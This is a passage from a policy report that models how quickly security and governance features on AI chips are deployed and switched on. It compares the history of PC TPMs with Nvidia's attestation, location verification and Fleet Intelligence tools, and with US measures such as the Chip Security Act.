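- R(t) is the share of all units in service whose answer someone relies on.
- s is the share of units with the feature that are switched on.
- q is the share of switched-on units that are provisioned.
- u is the share of provisioned units that are in use.
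- r is the share of units in use that someone relies on.

Each factor is measured only among the units that passed the previous stage. Suppose 60% of a company's TPMs are switched on and 50% are provisioned. Every provisioned chip must also be on, so q is 50/60, or 83%. Multiplying 60% by 50% would count the switched-off chips twice and give 30% instead of the correct 50%.

Losses accumulate even when most units pass each stage. If 90% of units have the feature and 90% of those remaining pass each of the four later stages, only 59% of units are relied on.

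The share in use is P(t) × s × q × u. Nobody measured s, q and u separately for the TPM, but the 1 to 2% estimate covers their product, because it compares chips in use with chips shipped. In the stock that doubles every year, presence reaches 90% after 3.3 years, when only 0.9 to 1.8% of units are in use. Waiting longer raises that share only slightly, because it cannot exceed 2% until something other than the hardware changes.

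Now suppose that owners switch on 92.5% of the units that have the feature, the share of Battlefield 6 players who had Secure Boot on by the end of the open beta, and that software uses every unit that is on. To find when a given share of all units is in use, let c be s × q × u and X the target:

t = ln(c / (c − X)) / (g + d)

With c = 92.5% and X = 90%, the fraction is 0.925 / 0.025, or 37. The natural logarithm of 37 is 3.61, and dividing by 0.69 gives 5.2 years. Leaving 7.5% of the units off adds almost two years because presence has to reach 97.3% to make up for them. If c is 90% or less, deployment never reaches the target.

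A target just below the ceiling is also very sensitive to small errors in the estimate of c. A 90% target takes 4.2 years to reach if c is 95%, but 6.5 years if c is 91%. A government would have to know the share of owners who would leave the feature off to within a point or two before it could promise a date for that target. An 80% target would be much safer, because it takes 2.9 years if c is 92.5% and 3.0 years if c is 91%.

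### The growth of AI computing capacity

A new feature spreads through the stock of AI chips faster than in the doubling example. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that quarterly additions of computing capacity have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If the whole stock grows at that rate, g is ln 2.5, or about 0.92. A feature built into every new chip is then in 60% of capacity after one year, 84% after two and 90% after 2.5.

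| Share of capacity with the feature that is in use | Years to 90% in use if the stock doubles yearly | If it grows 2.5× a year | If it grows 3× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.3 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| 95% | 4.2 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| 92.5% | 5.2 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| 91% | 6.5 | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| 90% or less | Never | Never | Never |

At the TPM's rate of use, only 0.9 to 1.8% of the capacity in the 2.5× column would be in use after 2.5 years. With faster growth, use would reach the same low percentage sooner.

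The 2.5× figure is the growth rate of capacity added each quarter, while g is the growth rate of the whole stock. The two rates are equal only after additions have grown steadily for some time. Epoch AI estimates that additions grew at roughly 6× a year in 2023, and after such a surge the stock keeps growing faster than additions for a while. It also estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, while additions were 2.7 times those of 2024. If additions now grow 2.5× a year, these figures imply that the stock will grow about 2.7× in 2026 and 2.6× in 2027. Using 2.5 for a feature that starts in 2027 is therefore pessimistic by about a month.

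The period used to estimate growth makes a bigger difference. Epoch AI earlier estimated growth of 3.3 times a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1, based on quarterly sales from 2022 onwards. At that rate, presence would reach 90% in 1.9 years, with a range of 1.6 to 2.3. The slower, more recent rate is the better guide to the next few years because the older one includes the surge of 2023. Growth could also slow further, and at 1.5 times a year presence would take 5.7 years to reach 90%.

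Retirement makes presence rise only slightly faster. In a stock that grows 2.5 times a year, nearly all the chips are young, so with a chip life of five years, Epoch AI's default assumption, owners retire only about 1% of the stock each year. That makes d about 0.01, not one-fifth. If every chip lasted exactly five years, presence would reach 90% after 2.4 years instead of 2.5. With a life of three years, the low end of the published range, it would take 2.0 years.

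### Delays in series and in parallel

Some delays have to follow one another, so their lengths add up. A maker can't ship a chip before designing it, and nobody could take ownership of a TPM 1.2 before someone had enabled it. An AI chip also has to be installed before it can do anything, and Epoch AI assumes about three months between sale and first operation. With that delay included, reaching 90% of working capacity takes about 2.75 years from the first full shipments.

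Other work can go on while the hardware spreads. Programmers can write the software, manufacturers can issue certificates and publish known good measurements, and somebody can build the verifier. These delays run in parallel, so only the longest affects the finishing date.

Suppose the hardware needs 2.5 years to reach 90% of capacity, the verifier takes 2 years to build, and testing the two together takes another 6 months. The system is ready after 3 years if work on the verifier starts at time 0, but after 5 years if it starts only once the hardware reaches 90%.

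Much of the TPM's delay came from doing work in sequence that could have been done in parallel. The first certified chip appeared six years after the version 1.2 specification, and Windows got its common programming interface almost three years after that. Developers and owners had good reason to wait for each other, so more computers came to have a TPM while the share of TPMs in use stayed near zero.

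Changing a feature's default can restart the count of deployment time. Suppose a maker ships a feature switched off for two years, then turns it on in new chips only. If capacity grows 2.5 times a year, the share switched on reaches 90% 4.5 years after the feature first shipped, because the older chips count as if they lacked it. If a firmware update can also switch on the chips already in service, the 84% of capacity that has the feature at the two-year mark could be on within weeks, and little of the two years is lost. A firmware update alone could not do this for TPM 1.2 in most PCs, because somebody had to press a key at each one.

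Whether a feature can be switched on remotely is therefore worth recording along with the seven dates, because it determines whether time spent dormant counts towards deployment or is mostly wasted.

### Counting chips or computing power

Counting chips gives a small, old chip the same weight as a large, new one. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* avoids this by converting every chip to "H100-equivalents", dividing the number of 8-bit operations it can perform each second by the number for Nvidia's H100. One of Nvidia's B300 chips equals about 2.5 H100s, and one of Google's older TPU v5e chips equals about a fifth of an H100. (Google's TPUs are AI processors, unrelated to TPMs.) A count of chips would give a B300 with a feature switched off the same weight as a TPU v5e, which has about one-thirteenth of the computing power.

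A whole generation's share of deployment also depends on whether we count chips or computing power. Epoch AI's *Methodology* cites Nvidia's chief executive as saying that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips by October 2025, excluding China. A feature found only in Blackwell would have been present in 43% of those chips. Because each Blackwell chip has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, the chips with the feature would have accounted for about 65% of the total computing power.

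The second figure is more useful for a feature meant to show who could train a large AI model, because training depends much more on total computing power than on the number of chips. A feature meant to track individual chips, such as one that detects smuggling, still requires a count of chips to show how many are unaccounted for.

The growth rate has to match the measure. The 2.5× rate describes computing power, so putting it in the formula gives a share of computing power. The number of chips grows more slowly because each generation is more powerful. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that in 2026, shipments of Google's TPUs through the chip designer Broadcom rose by about 65% in one quarter, while their total computing power doubled.

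Peak operations per second is an imperfect measure too, because memory and the links between chips also limit what a system can do. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6 times. If those rates continued, a new feature would be present in 90% of agent capacity after 1.5 years, and in 90% of 8-bit computing power after 2.4 years. A regulator concerned about running AI agents might prefer to measure agent capacity, but should expect that measure to change as software and workloads do.

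### When the units left off matter most

With no retirement, the stock reaches 90% presence by growing tenfold, and every old chip is still in service. The capacity without the feature is only 10% of the new total, but it equals the world's whole stock at time 0. Anyone who could gather enough of those chips could still do whatever was possible with them before the feature existed.

Among chip designs from Nvidia's V100 onwards, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a design's release and its last use in training one of the ten largest models at the time. When presence reaches 90%, developers could therefore still be training leading models on a design released one year before time 0.

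The formula treats the units left off as a random sample. But when a feature restricts people, the owners with the most to hide have the strongest reason to leave it off. EA concluded that this was true of most of the few Battlefield 6 players still without Secure Boot. A count of all players would show very high adoption even though many of the people the rule was meant to restrict had not turned the feature on.

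A feature can also be widely used worldwide but little used in the country where it matters. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Suppose a feature exists to check chips in a country with 10% of world capacity. If it is in use on 98% of capacity elsewhere and 20% of capacity there, the worldwide share is 90.2%, even though the feature is in use on only 20% of the capacity it exists to check.

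Concentrated ownership creates a similar problem. The five largest cloud and internet companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Agreements with them could produce a high worldwide figure very quickly, but readers could learn nothing from it about a buyer who acquired chips through a shell company.

Partial coverage can still deter people who can't tell which units are covered, such as the phone thieves who faced Apple's Activation Lock. But the operator of a data centre usually knows which of its chips have a feature switched on and can move forbidden work to the others. Partial coverage then protects against mistakes and careless violations, but not against a determined operator with enough uncovered chips for the job.

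It is therefore better to report the share in use separately for the group the feature is meant to check, weighted by computing power, and to give the absolute amount of capacity left uncovered. Where possible, it is also better to measure the outcome. EA_Leeuw explains that EA judges its anti-cheat work mainly by the share of matches a cheater affects, because a large number of bans does not prove that honest players had fair games. For AI chips, the nearest equivalent would be the share of large training runs done entirely on chips whose reports somebody had checked. That share would be hard to estimate, because unreported runs are the most likely to be missing from the data.

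## Governance features on AI chips: which are present and which are on

The AI chips that Nvidia, the largest seller, ships in late 2026 already contain the hardware for most of the governance features under discussion. Only the firmware signature check works on every chip from the start. The other features do nothing until an operator installs software or changes a setting, and most of them seem to have no published usage figures.

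| Feature on Nvidia's data-centre chips | In the hardware? | Default | Who can switch it on | What else it needs | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity key and attestation | Yes, since Hopper | Key set in the factory, but no program requests reports | The operator | A verifier, and someone to act on bad reports | No figure |
| Confidential computing | Yes, since Hopper | Off | The server's administrator | A suitable main processor and an encrypted virtual machine | No figure |
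| Signed firmware | Yes | On | Already on, and the operator cannot turn it off | The maker has to block old versions with known flaws | Every chip that starts |
| Location check | Mostly, since it can use the identity key | Off | The operator | Servers at known places and a list of permitted sites | Over 100,000 chips run Nvidia's tool |
| Metering and licensing | Activity counters, but no known tamper-proof meter | Counters on, no licence needed to run the chip | The operator, for the counters | A way for outsiders to trust the readings | No known use by a regulator |

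### Identity keys and attestation

Since the Hopper generation, Nvidia has given each data-centre GPU (graphics processing unit, the kind of chip it sells for AI) a private key in the factory. The key stays inside the chip, and a certificate from Nvidia confirms that it belongs to a genuine GPU. Unlike the buyer of a TPM 1.2, the buyer doesn't have to set an owner or create a first key.

Attestation on an Nvidia GPU works much as it does with a TPM, except that the verifier has a list of known good measurements, which companies checking their PCs lacked. Nvidia writes the GPU's firmware, publishes the expected values and runs a verification service. This makes attestation much easier to operate, but a government that distrusts Nvidia gains less from it, because Nvidia supplies both the certificate and the list.

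An operator still has to run software that requests the reports, such as Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring service for data centres. The service's integrity check supports only Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin generation, according to daily.dev, a news site for programmers. Hopper chips can sign reports too, but they do so as part of confidential computing, which may be why the service leaves them out.

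No one seems to have counted how many GPUs are checked through attestation, or how many customers refuse to send data to a GPU that fails the check.

### Confidential computing

Suppose a hospital rents GPUs from a cloud company to analyse patient records. The company's administrators control the server and could normally read the records from its memory while the program runs. In confidential computing mode, the server's main processor encrypts the memory of the hospital's virtual machine, the processor and the GPU encrypt the data they exchange, and the GPU blocks outside access to its memory. Before sending the records, the hospital can request an attestation, which shows whether the GPU is genuine and in this mode, and withhold the records if it isn't.

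This mode could also help inspectors check compliance with an AI treaty. They might run an agreed program alongside a developer's training run and learn only whether the run broke a limit, without seeing the developer's model. But confidential computing can make a regulator's job harder, because it stops a cloud company from seeing what its customers compute.

GPUs ship with the mode off. The administrator of the physical server can turn it on with a command and a GPU reset, and the setting survives later restarts. A customer who rents a virtual machine on that server cannot change it. The mode also requires compatible drivers and a processor that can encrypt virtual machines, such as recent server models from AMD and Intel. This setup needs more components than TPM 1.2 did, but nobody has to press a key at each machine, so a data centre can set up thousands of GPUs by script.

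Nvidia's confidential mode can be set to "on", "off" or a developer setting, in which programs run much as they would with the mode on but without its full protection. An inventory that counted every GPU not set to "off" would therefore overstate how many protect their users' data.

Many owners have little reason to turn on confidential mode. Encrypting the traffic between the processor and the GPU takes time, and on Hopper the fast links between GPUs carry unencrypted data, which complicates work that needs several GPUs. Blackwell can encrypt those links. But a company that trains its own model in its own data centre has no outside administrator to guard against, so it may see no benefit even if the slowdown is small. Cloud customers with sensitive data have more reason to use it, and Microsoft and Google rent out machines with H100s in confidential mode. Neither seems to have published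 how many customers use them.

### Signed firmware

An Nvidia data-centre GPU checks the signature on its firmware at each start and runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed. The operator cannot turn this off. The feature is "in use" and "relied on" from the first start, because the chip itself acts on the result of the check.

Nvidia's old firmware versions also have valid signatures, so if one has a flaw that lets an operator falsify reports, the operator could reinstall it. Rollback protection can prevent this by storing a minimum version number in the chip, which the maker can raise but nobody can lower. It helps only if the maker raises the minimum after finding a serious flaw. Makers have a reason to hesitate, because customers sometimes need to return to an older version when an update causes trouble. How often Nvidia raises the minimum is not publicly known.

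One signed release can undo a restriction, as happened with Nvidia's RTX 3060 gaming card. Nvidia launched the card in February 2021 with a limiter that roughly halved its speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ether. Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally released a test driver without the limiter. Miners could keep using that driver after Nvidia withdrew it, because the card did not require a newer one.

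### Working out a chip's location from signal delay

The simplest way to locate a GPU is to look up its internet address, but an operator can make the address misleading by routing traffic through another country. A check based on signal delay is harder to defeat, because no signal travels faster than light.

A server at a known place sends the GPU a random number and starts a clock. The GPU signs the number with its identity key and sends it back, and the server stops the clock. The chip can be no farther away than:

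d = v × (T − p) / 2

Here T is the round-trip time, p is the shortest time in which the GPU could have signed, and v is the speed of the signal. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets the answer after 8 milliseconds, and signing takes at least 2, the signal spent at most 3 milliseconds travelling each way, so the GPU is within 600 km. Some links are faster than ordinary fibre, so a cautious verifier would use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, which raises the limit to 900 km. Sanya, one of the Chinese cities closest to Singapore, is about 2,000 km away, so the GPU cannot be there on either assumption.

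The actual distance is usually much shorter than the limit, because cables bend and network equipment adds delays. An operator can make a GPU look farther away by adding delay, but cannot make it look closer. If a smuggler used an ordinary computer in Singapore to forward the question to a GPU in Sanya, the round trip would add at least 13 milliseconds, even at the speed of light in a vacuum, and the answer would arrive too late. The method would fail if the smuggler extracted the GPU's private key, because the computer in Singapore could then sign the answer itself.

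The precision of location verification depends on how well the verifier knows the delays. Each millisecond of uncertainty in the round-trip time adds about 100 km of uncertainty to the distance over fibre. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method is at best accurate to about 20 miles (32 km, or 0.3 milliseconds of round-trip time). At that accuracy, it can distinguish Singapore from China but not from Johor Bahru, just across the Malaysian border. The method also can't show who is using a GPU, so a chip in Singapore would pass even if a banned company were renting it over the internet.

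Location checks based on delay don't require a new chip if the existing one has a usable identity key. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that developers have demonstrated them with Nvidia H100s. The missing parts are mostly outside the chip: servers close enough to the permitted sites, software that requests the chips' answers, and a list of where each GPU should be. A small circuit that always answered in the same very short time would make the checks more precise, but it would require new hardware. A satellite receiver would also require new hardware, and it might get no signal inside a data centre.

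### Nvidia's opt-in software

Nvidia announced its monitoring software in December 2025 under the title "Opt-In NVIDIA Software Enables Data Center Fleet Management". It presented the software mainly as a way to keep GPUs running, though customers could also use it to see where their GPUs were. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Previews GPU Fleet Monitoring Service for AI Data Centers* describes a design in which customers install the software themselves and it sends readings from their GPUs to Nvidia's cloud. Nvidia emphasised that the software contained no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors.

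This fits the position Nvidia had taken in August 2025, under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Nvidia's main argument is that attackers can exploit any control that an outsider can trigger. This is a serious objection to a remote off switch, since a stolen key might let someone shut down thousands of GPUs at once. It is a much weaker objection to a location check that only reports, although the operator still has to send data about its systems to someone else.

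The software became generally available in May 2026 as Fleet Intelligence. According to Nvidia's launch post, it collects readings such as processor and memory use, hardware errors, and differences in drivers or firmware. The service is free, and anyone can inspect the source code of the program that runs on the customer's server. The service estimates location from server readings and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

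An opt-in tool is a poor way to find smuggled chips, because smugglers won't install it. Nvidia announced a partial change to its opt-in policy on 30 November 2026. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company will require the tool for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States. Customers can use it to verify their GPUs' identity and location for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls. Nvidia gave no start date, list of covered models or penalty for refusing.

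Nvidia says its Fleet Intelligence tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs. If the total is close to 100,000, that is about 1.4% of the 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips Nvidia had shipped outside China by October 2025, and a smaller share of the GPUs now in service. This happens to match the 1 to 2% estimate for TPMs around 2010, but Fleet Intelligence had been generally available for only about six months. It is also one of several tools, and the figure doesn't show how many operators monitor their GPUs in other ways, or how many of the covered GPUs pass an attestation or have their location checked.

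The new requirement could raise use quickly because Nvidia can withhold something its customers badly want. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the server supplier International Computer Concepts, which has customers in Malaysia, told Martin that if promising to install the tool helped get approval for GPUs, "by all means, we're going to do it". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report that cloud companies in the region must join a monitoring programme to become official partners.

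The companies most likely to comply are those that buy openly from Nvidia. A smuggled GPU would show up only as one that had stopped reporting or had never started. To notice it, somebody would need to compare the reports with a list of every GPU sold and then find out what happened to the missing ones, some of which would be broken or in storage. BIS might struggle to do this. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the bureau's resources as extremely constrained.

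### Metering and licensing

Nvidia's GPUs already measure how busy they are, and Fleet Intelligence collects those readings. A regulator could in principle use them to estimate how much computing a company had done. However, the readings pass through software on the operator's own server, where the operator could change them. To be trustworthy, a meter would need the GPU to keep and sign a running total that the operator can't reset. No maker is known to offer this for regulators.

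Chip makers have used licences to control functions and performance. Intel has sold licences that switch on extra functions in some server processors after purchase. Nvidia's software for sharing one GPU among several virtual machines limits performance if it can't obtain a licence. These are commercial arrangements, and software enforces the Nvidia licence, so neither makes a chip stop working without a government's permission. They do show that makers can run licence systems when they earn money from them. No government seems to require a licence check inside an AI chip.

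### The Chip Security Act

US lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop AI chips from being smuggled into China. The original version, summarised in PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, gave exporters 180 days to fit their chips with a way to verify their location. It also required exporters to tell the Commerce Department if a chip was diverted, tampered with or found somewhere other than its licensed location.

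The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a looser version in March 2026. Its central requirement, which *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes, gives the Commerce Department one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on any covered chip that is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism must, as far as practicable, make it possible to verify reliably whether the chip has been illegally diverted.

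The definition of a chip security mechanism covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, including "periodic on-site audits or inventories". The Commerce Department chooses which to require, and one is enough. If it chose only audits, a chip with no governance features could comply. Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections could be predictable, giving a smuggler time to bring chips back or hide the evidence. Inspections at random or at very short notice would be harder to evade.

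The committee's text also limits the department to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment". This seems to rule out anything that needs a redesigned chip and to favour features already present, such as identity keys, which would make the one-year deadline easier to meet. The limit also makes the dispute over feasibility important. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff privately told him the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment, but its announcement about neoclouds two weeks later makes his account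 more believable.

The bill does not require a kill switch. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy page supporting the bill, quotes a clause under which the bill should not be read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.) Nvidia's position on this is the same as the bill's. A GPU that failed its location check would therefore keep running, and the check would matter only if an official or the chip's maker followed up.

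Congress has not yet passed the bill. On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which includes the measure, and *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote that week. The Business Times, in *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), expected Congress to pass the package within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so including the measure in it improves the measure's chances. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes the chip measure as directing the Commerce Department to require "location tracking or inventory monitoring", so the negotiated text apparently still allows either a feature on the chip or a check on paper.

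If the president signed the bill at the end of December with the committee's deadline intact, the requirement could start as late as the end of 2027. It would not apply to GPUs already abroad unless someone moved or resold them. If capacity abroad grew 2.5 times a year, the rate used earlier, and every new GPU were covered, about 60% of that capacity would be covered a year after the start.

### The Commerce Department's rule on remote access

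A separate rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", which BIS issued in November 2026, is already in effect. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) dates it to 16 November, with effect from 19 November. Data centres outside the United States now need a licence to supply more than 12 million points of processing performance to companies headquartered in China. Those already above the limit have until 17 February 2027. If these are the points used elsewhere in US export rules, an H100 scores about 15,800, and the limit is roughly 760 H100s.

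Martin reports that the rule also requires licences for exporting advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. As described, it doesn't require any feature on the chips. To comply, a data centre needs to know who its customers are and where they are headquartered, and a chip's location check provides neither piece of information. Nvidia has reportedly begun asking neoclouds for customer lists before allocating GPUs to them, which comes closer to providing that information than any hardware feature does.

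| Measure | Status on 9 December 2026 | Must a chip feature be present? | Must it be switched on? | Must someone rely on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | In the House's defence bill, not yet passed | Only if the Commerce Department chooses a method that uses the chip | Yes, in that case | Partly, if the final text keeps the duty to report diversion |
| Commerce rule on remote access | In effect since 19 November | No | No | No |
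| Nvidia's requirement for neoclouds outside the US | Announced on 30 November, with no start date | Yes, for chips that sign their reports | Yes | Only if Nvidia or BIS acts on the results |
| Foster's planned bill on operating licences | Not yet introduced | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Of the four plans, only Foster's would require the chip to pass a check before anyone could use it. He told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce a bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs and verification before a GPU could connect. This would avoid the problem of reports that nobody reads, but Nvidia would probably oppose it much more strongly, since a GPU that needs permission to connect is hard to distinguish from one with a kill switch.

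## How far the TPM record applies to AI chips

Most of the work that kept TPMs switched off, such as pressing a key at every PC, would not be needed for AI chips. The experience of companies that did switch their TPMs on is more relevant, because attestation on PCs stalled when nobody was ready to check the reports. The record is least informative about operators who want to avoid being checked, because a company that ignored its TPMs in 2008 was usually indifferent to them.

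| | PCs with a TPM 1.2 | Data-centre AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the default | Many PC makers | A few chip designers, above all Nvidia |
| Who owns the machines | Millions of companies and households | Five companies own about 71% of the computing power |
| How to switch a feature on | Usually a person at each machine | A script, for most features |
| Time for new hardware to reach 90% | About 7 years | About 2.5 years |
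| Owner's attitude to the feature | Mostly indifferent | Sometimes hostile |
| Who has to check the reports | The company that owns the PC | Often a government or another outsider |

### What should shorten the gap

Nvidia designs its GPUs and writes their firmware, so it can choose one default for most of the world's AI chips. Only a few governments would have to agree on it. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, points out in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) that a small number of allied countries contain the whole supply chain for the most advanced chips.

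AI chips also have few large operators, which the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists among the properties that make computing power practical to verify. A large operator has specialists who manage firmware centrally, and it may want attestation for its own protection. According to CNAS, Google already uses on-chip mechanisms to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. Few companies had a comparable reason to run attestation on their office PCs.

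AI computing power is also growing so fast that a default Nvidia changes in 2027 would cover most of the world's total by 2029. A PC maker's change in 2007 took most of a decade to spread through the PCs in use.

### What should lengthen it

A company that left its TPMs off gained little beyond some saved labour, but an operator that secretly rents GPUs to a banned customer can make a lot of money by keeping a location or identity check off, and can pay engineers to keep it off.

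Some of the chips are already in places where US officials cannot inspect them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total computing power. Legal sales add to the problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) warns that the licence terms for Nvidia's H200, which the United States now allows China to buy, are difficult to audit and enforce.

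Having one dominant designer helps less than it seems to, because Nvidia often doesn't know who the final owner is. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that a chip may pass through several companies, including a server maker, a distributor and a reseller, before it reaches its user. Nvidia can put a condition in its contract with the first of these companies but may have no contract with the last.

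Other chips run offline, sometimes for good security reasons, and can't respond to a verifier's requests. For these, *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) suggests periodic reauthorisation, attestation whenever they are connected, and inspections. Inspections again require the visits to individual machines that made the TPM 1.2 so expensive to set up, though an inspector can check thousands of GPUs in one building.

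AI chips may also lack a verifier. In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, said that BIS, which enforces US export controls, had no reliable way to know where chips go after the first export. The equipment for a location check would be cheap. Transformer reports an estimate from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total.

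Staffing and running the system is harder. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, recommends that a third party certified by BIS operate the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. It also recommends that a single body keep a list of where each chip is supposed to be, even after the chip changes hands. Without that list, a server can establish that a GPU is in Malaysia but not whether it is supposed to be there.

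### Dormant hardware as an option

CNAS argued in 2024 that once the most powerful chips had the required features, governments "need not" use those features immediately, but could respond quickly if a threat appeared. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) calls this "optionality" and argues that research must begin before a need arises because hardware takes so long to reach production.

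Suppose every new chip has a feature from time 0, capacity grows 2.5 times a year, and a government decides three years later that it needs the feature. By then, about 94% of capacity has it. If the government had to start from nothing at that point, and design took 18 months, it would wait about four years for 90% of capacity to have the feature. Including the feature early avoids that wait, provided that someone can switch it on in the installed chips and it works.

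Windows 11 is the best evidence for this argument. Microsoft could require a TPM 2.0 in 2021 because many PCs already had one, and people whose processor had a TPM that was switched off only needed to change a setting. Activision could later require attestation without waiting for players to buy new hardware.

The hundreds of millions of TPMs that lay dormant before 2012 are evidence against relying on security hardware shipped early to be available for use later. Nearly all of them were version 1.2 or older, so they did not meet the Windows 11 requirement, and their owners had thrown most of them away by the time it took effect. The industry learned from that version's faults, but the dormant chips themselves were never put to use. The period in which a dormant feature on an AI chip could be useful is probably shorter. The median design was last used in a leading training run 3.9 years after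 release, so a government that waits five years will mostly be activating the feature on chips that matter less for training the strongest models. Makers can keep the option open by including the feature in each new generation.

An unused feature also goes untested. The faults in AMD's firmware TPMs were discovered only when Windows 11 and Call of Duty made people use them. Suppose a feature on an AI chip has a flaw that firmware can't fix, and corrected chips take a year to design and ship. If operators use the feature from the start and find the flaw after three months, corrected chips make up about 80% of capacity by year three. If nobody tries the feature until year three, none of the chips installed by then has a working version, and reaching 80% takes another 2.75 years.

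An attacker might be the first to find a flaw in an AI chip's unused security hardware, and keep it secret. CNAS warns that commercial security features aren't usually designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, note that such an attacker may be able to extract the keys used for location checks. They propose identifying each GPU by its physical characteristics instead, and re-identified up to 100% of GPUs in small tests. A government that counted dormant keys as protection might learn of the weakness only after relying on the keys in a treaty.

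Leaving a feature unused also discourages developers, as it did with the TPM. The option argument is therefore a strong reason to include circuits and keys, which nobody can add to a finished chip, but a weak reason to leave the whole system unused. A maker could keep a feature off for most customers while a few data centres run it every day, which would expose many of the faults and give programmers a reason to write the software. CNAS also recommends a public prize for finding flaws in the security features of current chips.

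### What has to be ready

The option is worth having only if someone can use it when it is needed. That depends on at least four conditions, and the chips Nvidia now sells meet about half of them.

| Condition | TPM 1.2 | Nvidia's data-centre GPUs in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation without physical access | Usually no | Yes, if the operator cooperates |
| Keys and certificates loaded at the factory | Often missing | Yes, since Hopper |
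| A verifier | Each company had to build one | Nvidia checks identity and firmware, but no government system checks location |
| Legal authority to require activation | None | Very limited for chips already in use |

The last condition gets the least attention. The committee's version of the Chip Security Act, which Rehman quotes, lets the Commerce Department require stronger mechanisms "at the time the product is exported, reexported, or in-country transferred". This gives the department power over new shipments, but not the power to order a data centre in Malaysia to switch on a feature in GPUs it already has, which is how an installed base is supposed to be useful. An export law also doesn't cover the roughly 72% of AI computing power in the United States, so a treaty that covered American training runs would need separate legislation.

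One remedy is to require in the original export licence that the buyer turn on the feature if BIS asks. CNAS proposed a stronger measure for exports to places with a high risk of smuggling, a firmware update that ties the chip's operation to the terms of its export licence. Either would have to be in place before the chips left the country.

Authority is also effective only with leverage. Nvidia's power to refuse sales matters a lot to a growing cloud company, but much less to a smuggler who has never bought from Nvidia and doesn't expect to.

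### Published lead times

Much of the literature on AI chips relies on a single estimate from January 2024, when CNAS judged that leading firms could build adequately secure mechanisms with 18 months to four years of technical effort. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) uses the same range and adds four years for "sufficiently widespread deployment", a figure from the same CNAS authors, for a total of 5.5 to 8 years. The blog post *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* also treats the CNAS forecast as the best available, but shortens it by about a year for the most secure version. It notes that CNAS seems to have assumed chip companies would lead the work, which they have not done for tamper protection.

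| Estimate | What it covers | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months to 4 years (CNAS) | Development by leading chip firms | A finished design |
| A further 4 years (Ansari, from the CNAS authors) | Widespread deployment | Present in enough chips |
| 2 to 3 years (Transformer) | A major change to a chip's architecture | New chips |
| As little as 6 months (IAPS, in Transformer) | Location checks with keys already in Nvidia's chips | A working system, with no estimate of how many operators use it |
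| Up to 4 years (committee text, in Rehman) | A legal requirement for stronger mechanisms | The date from which new exports must comply |

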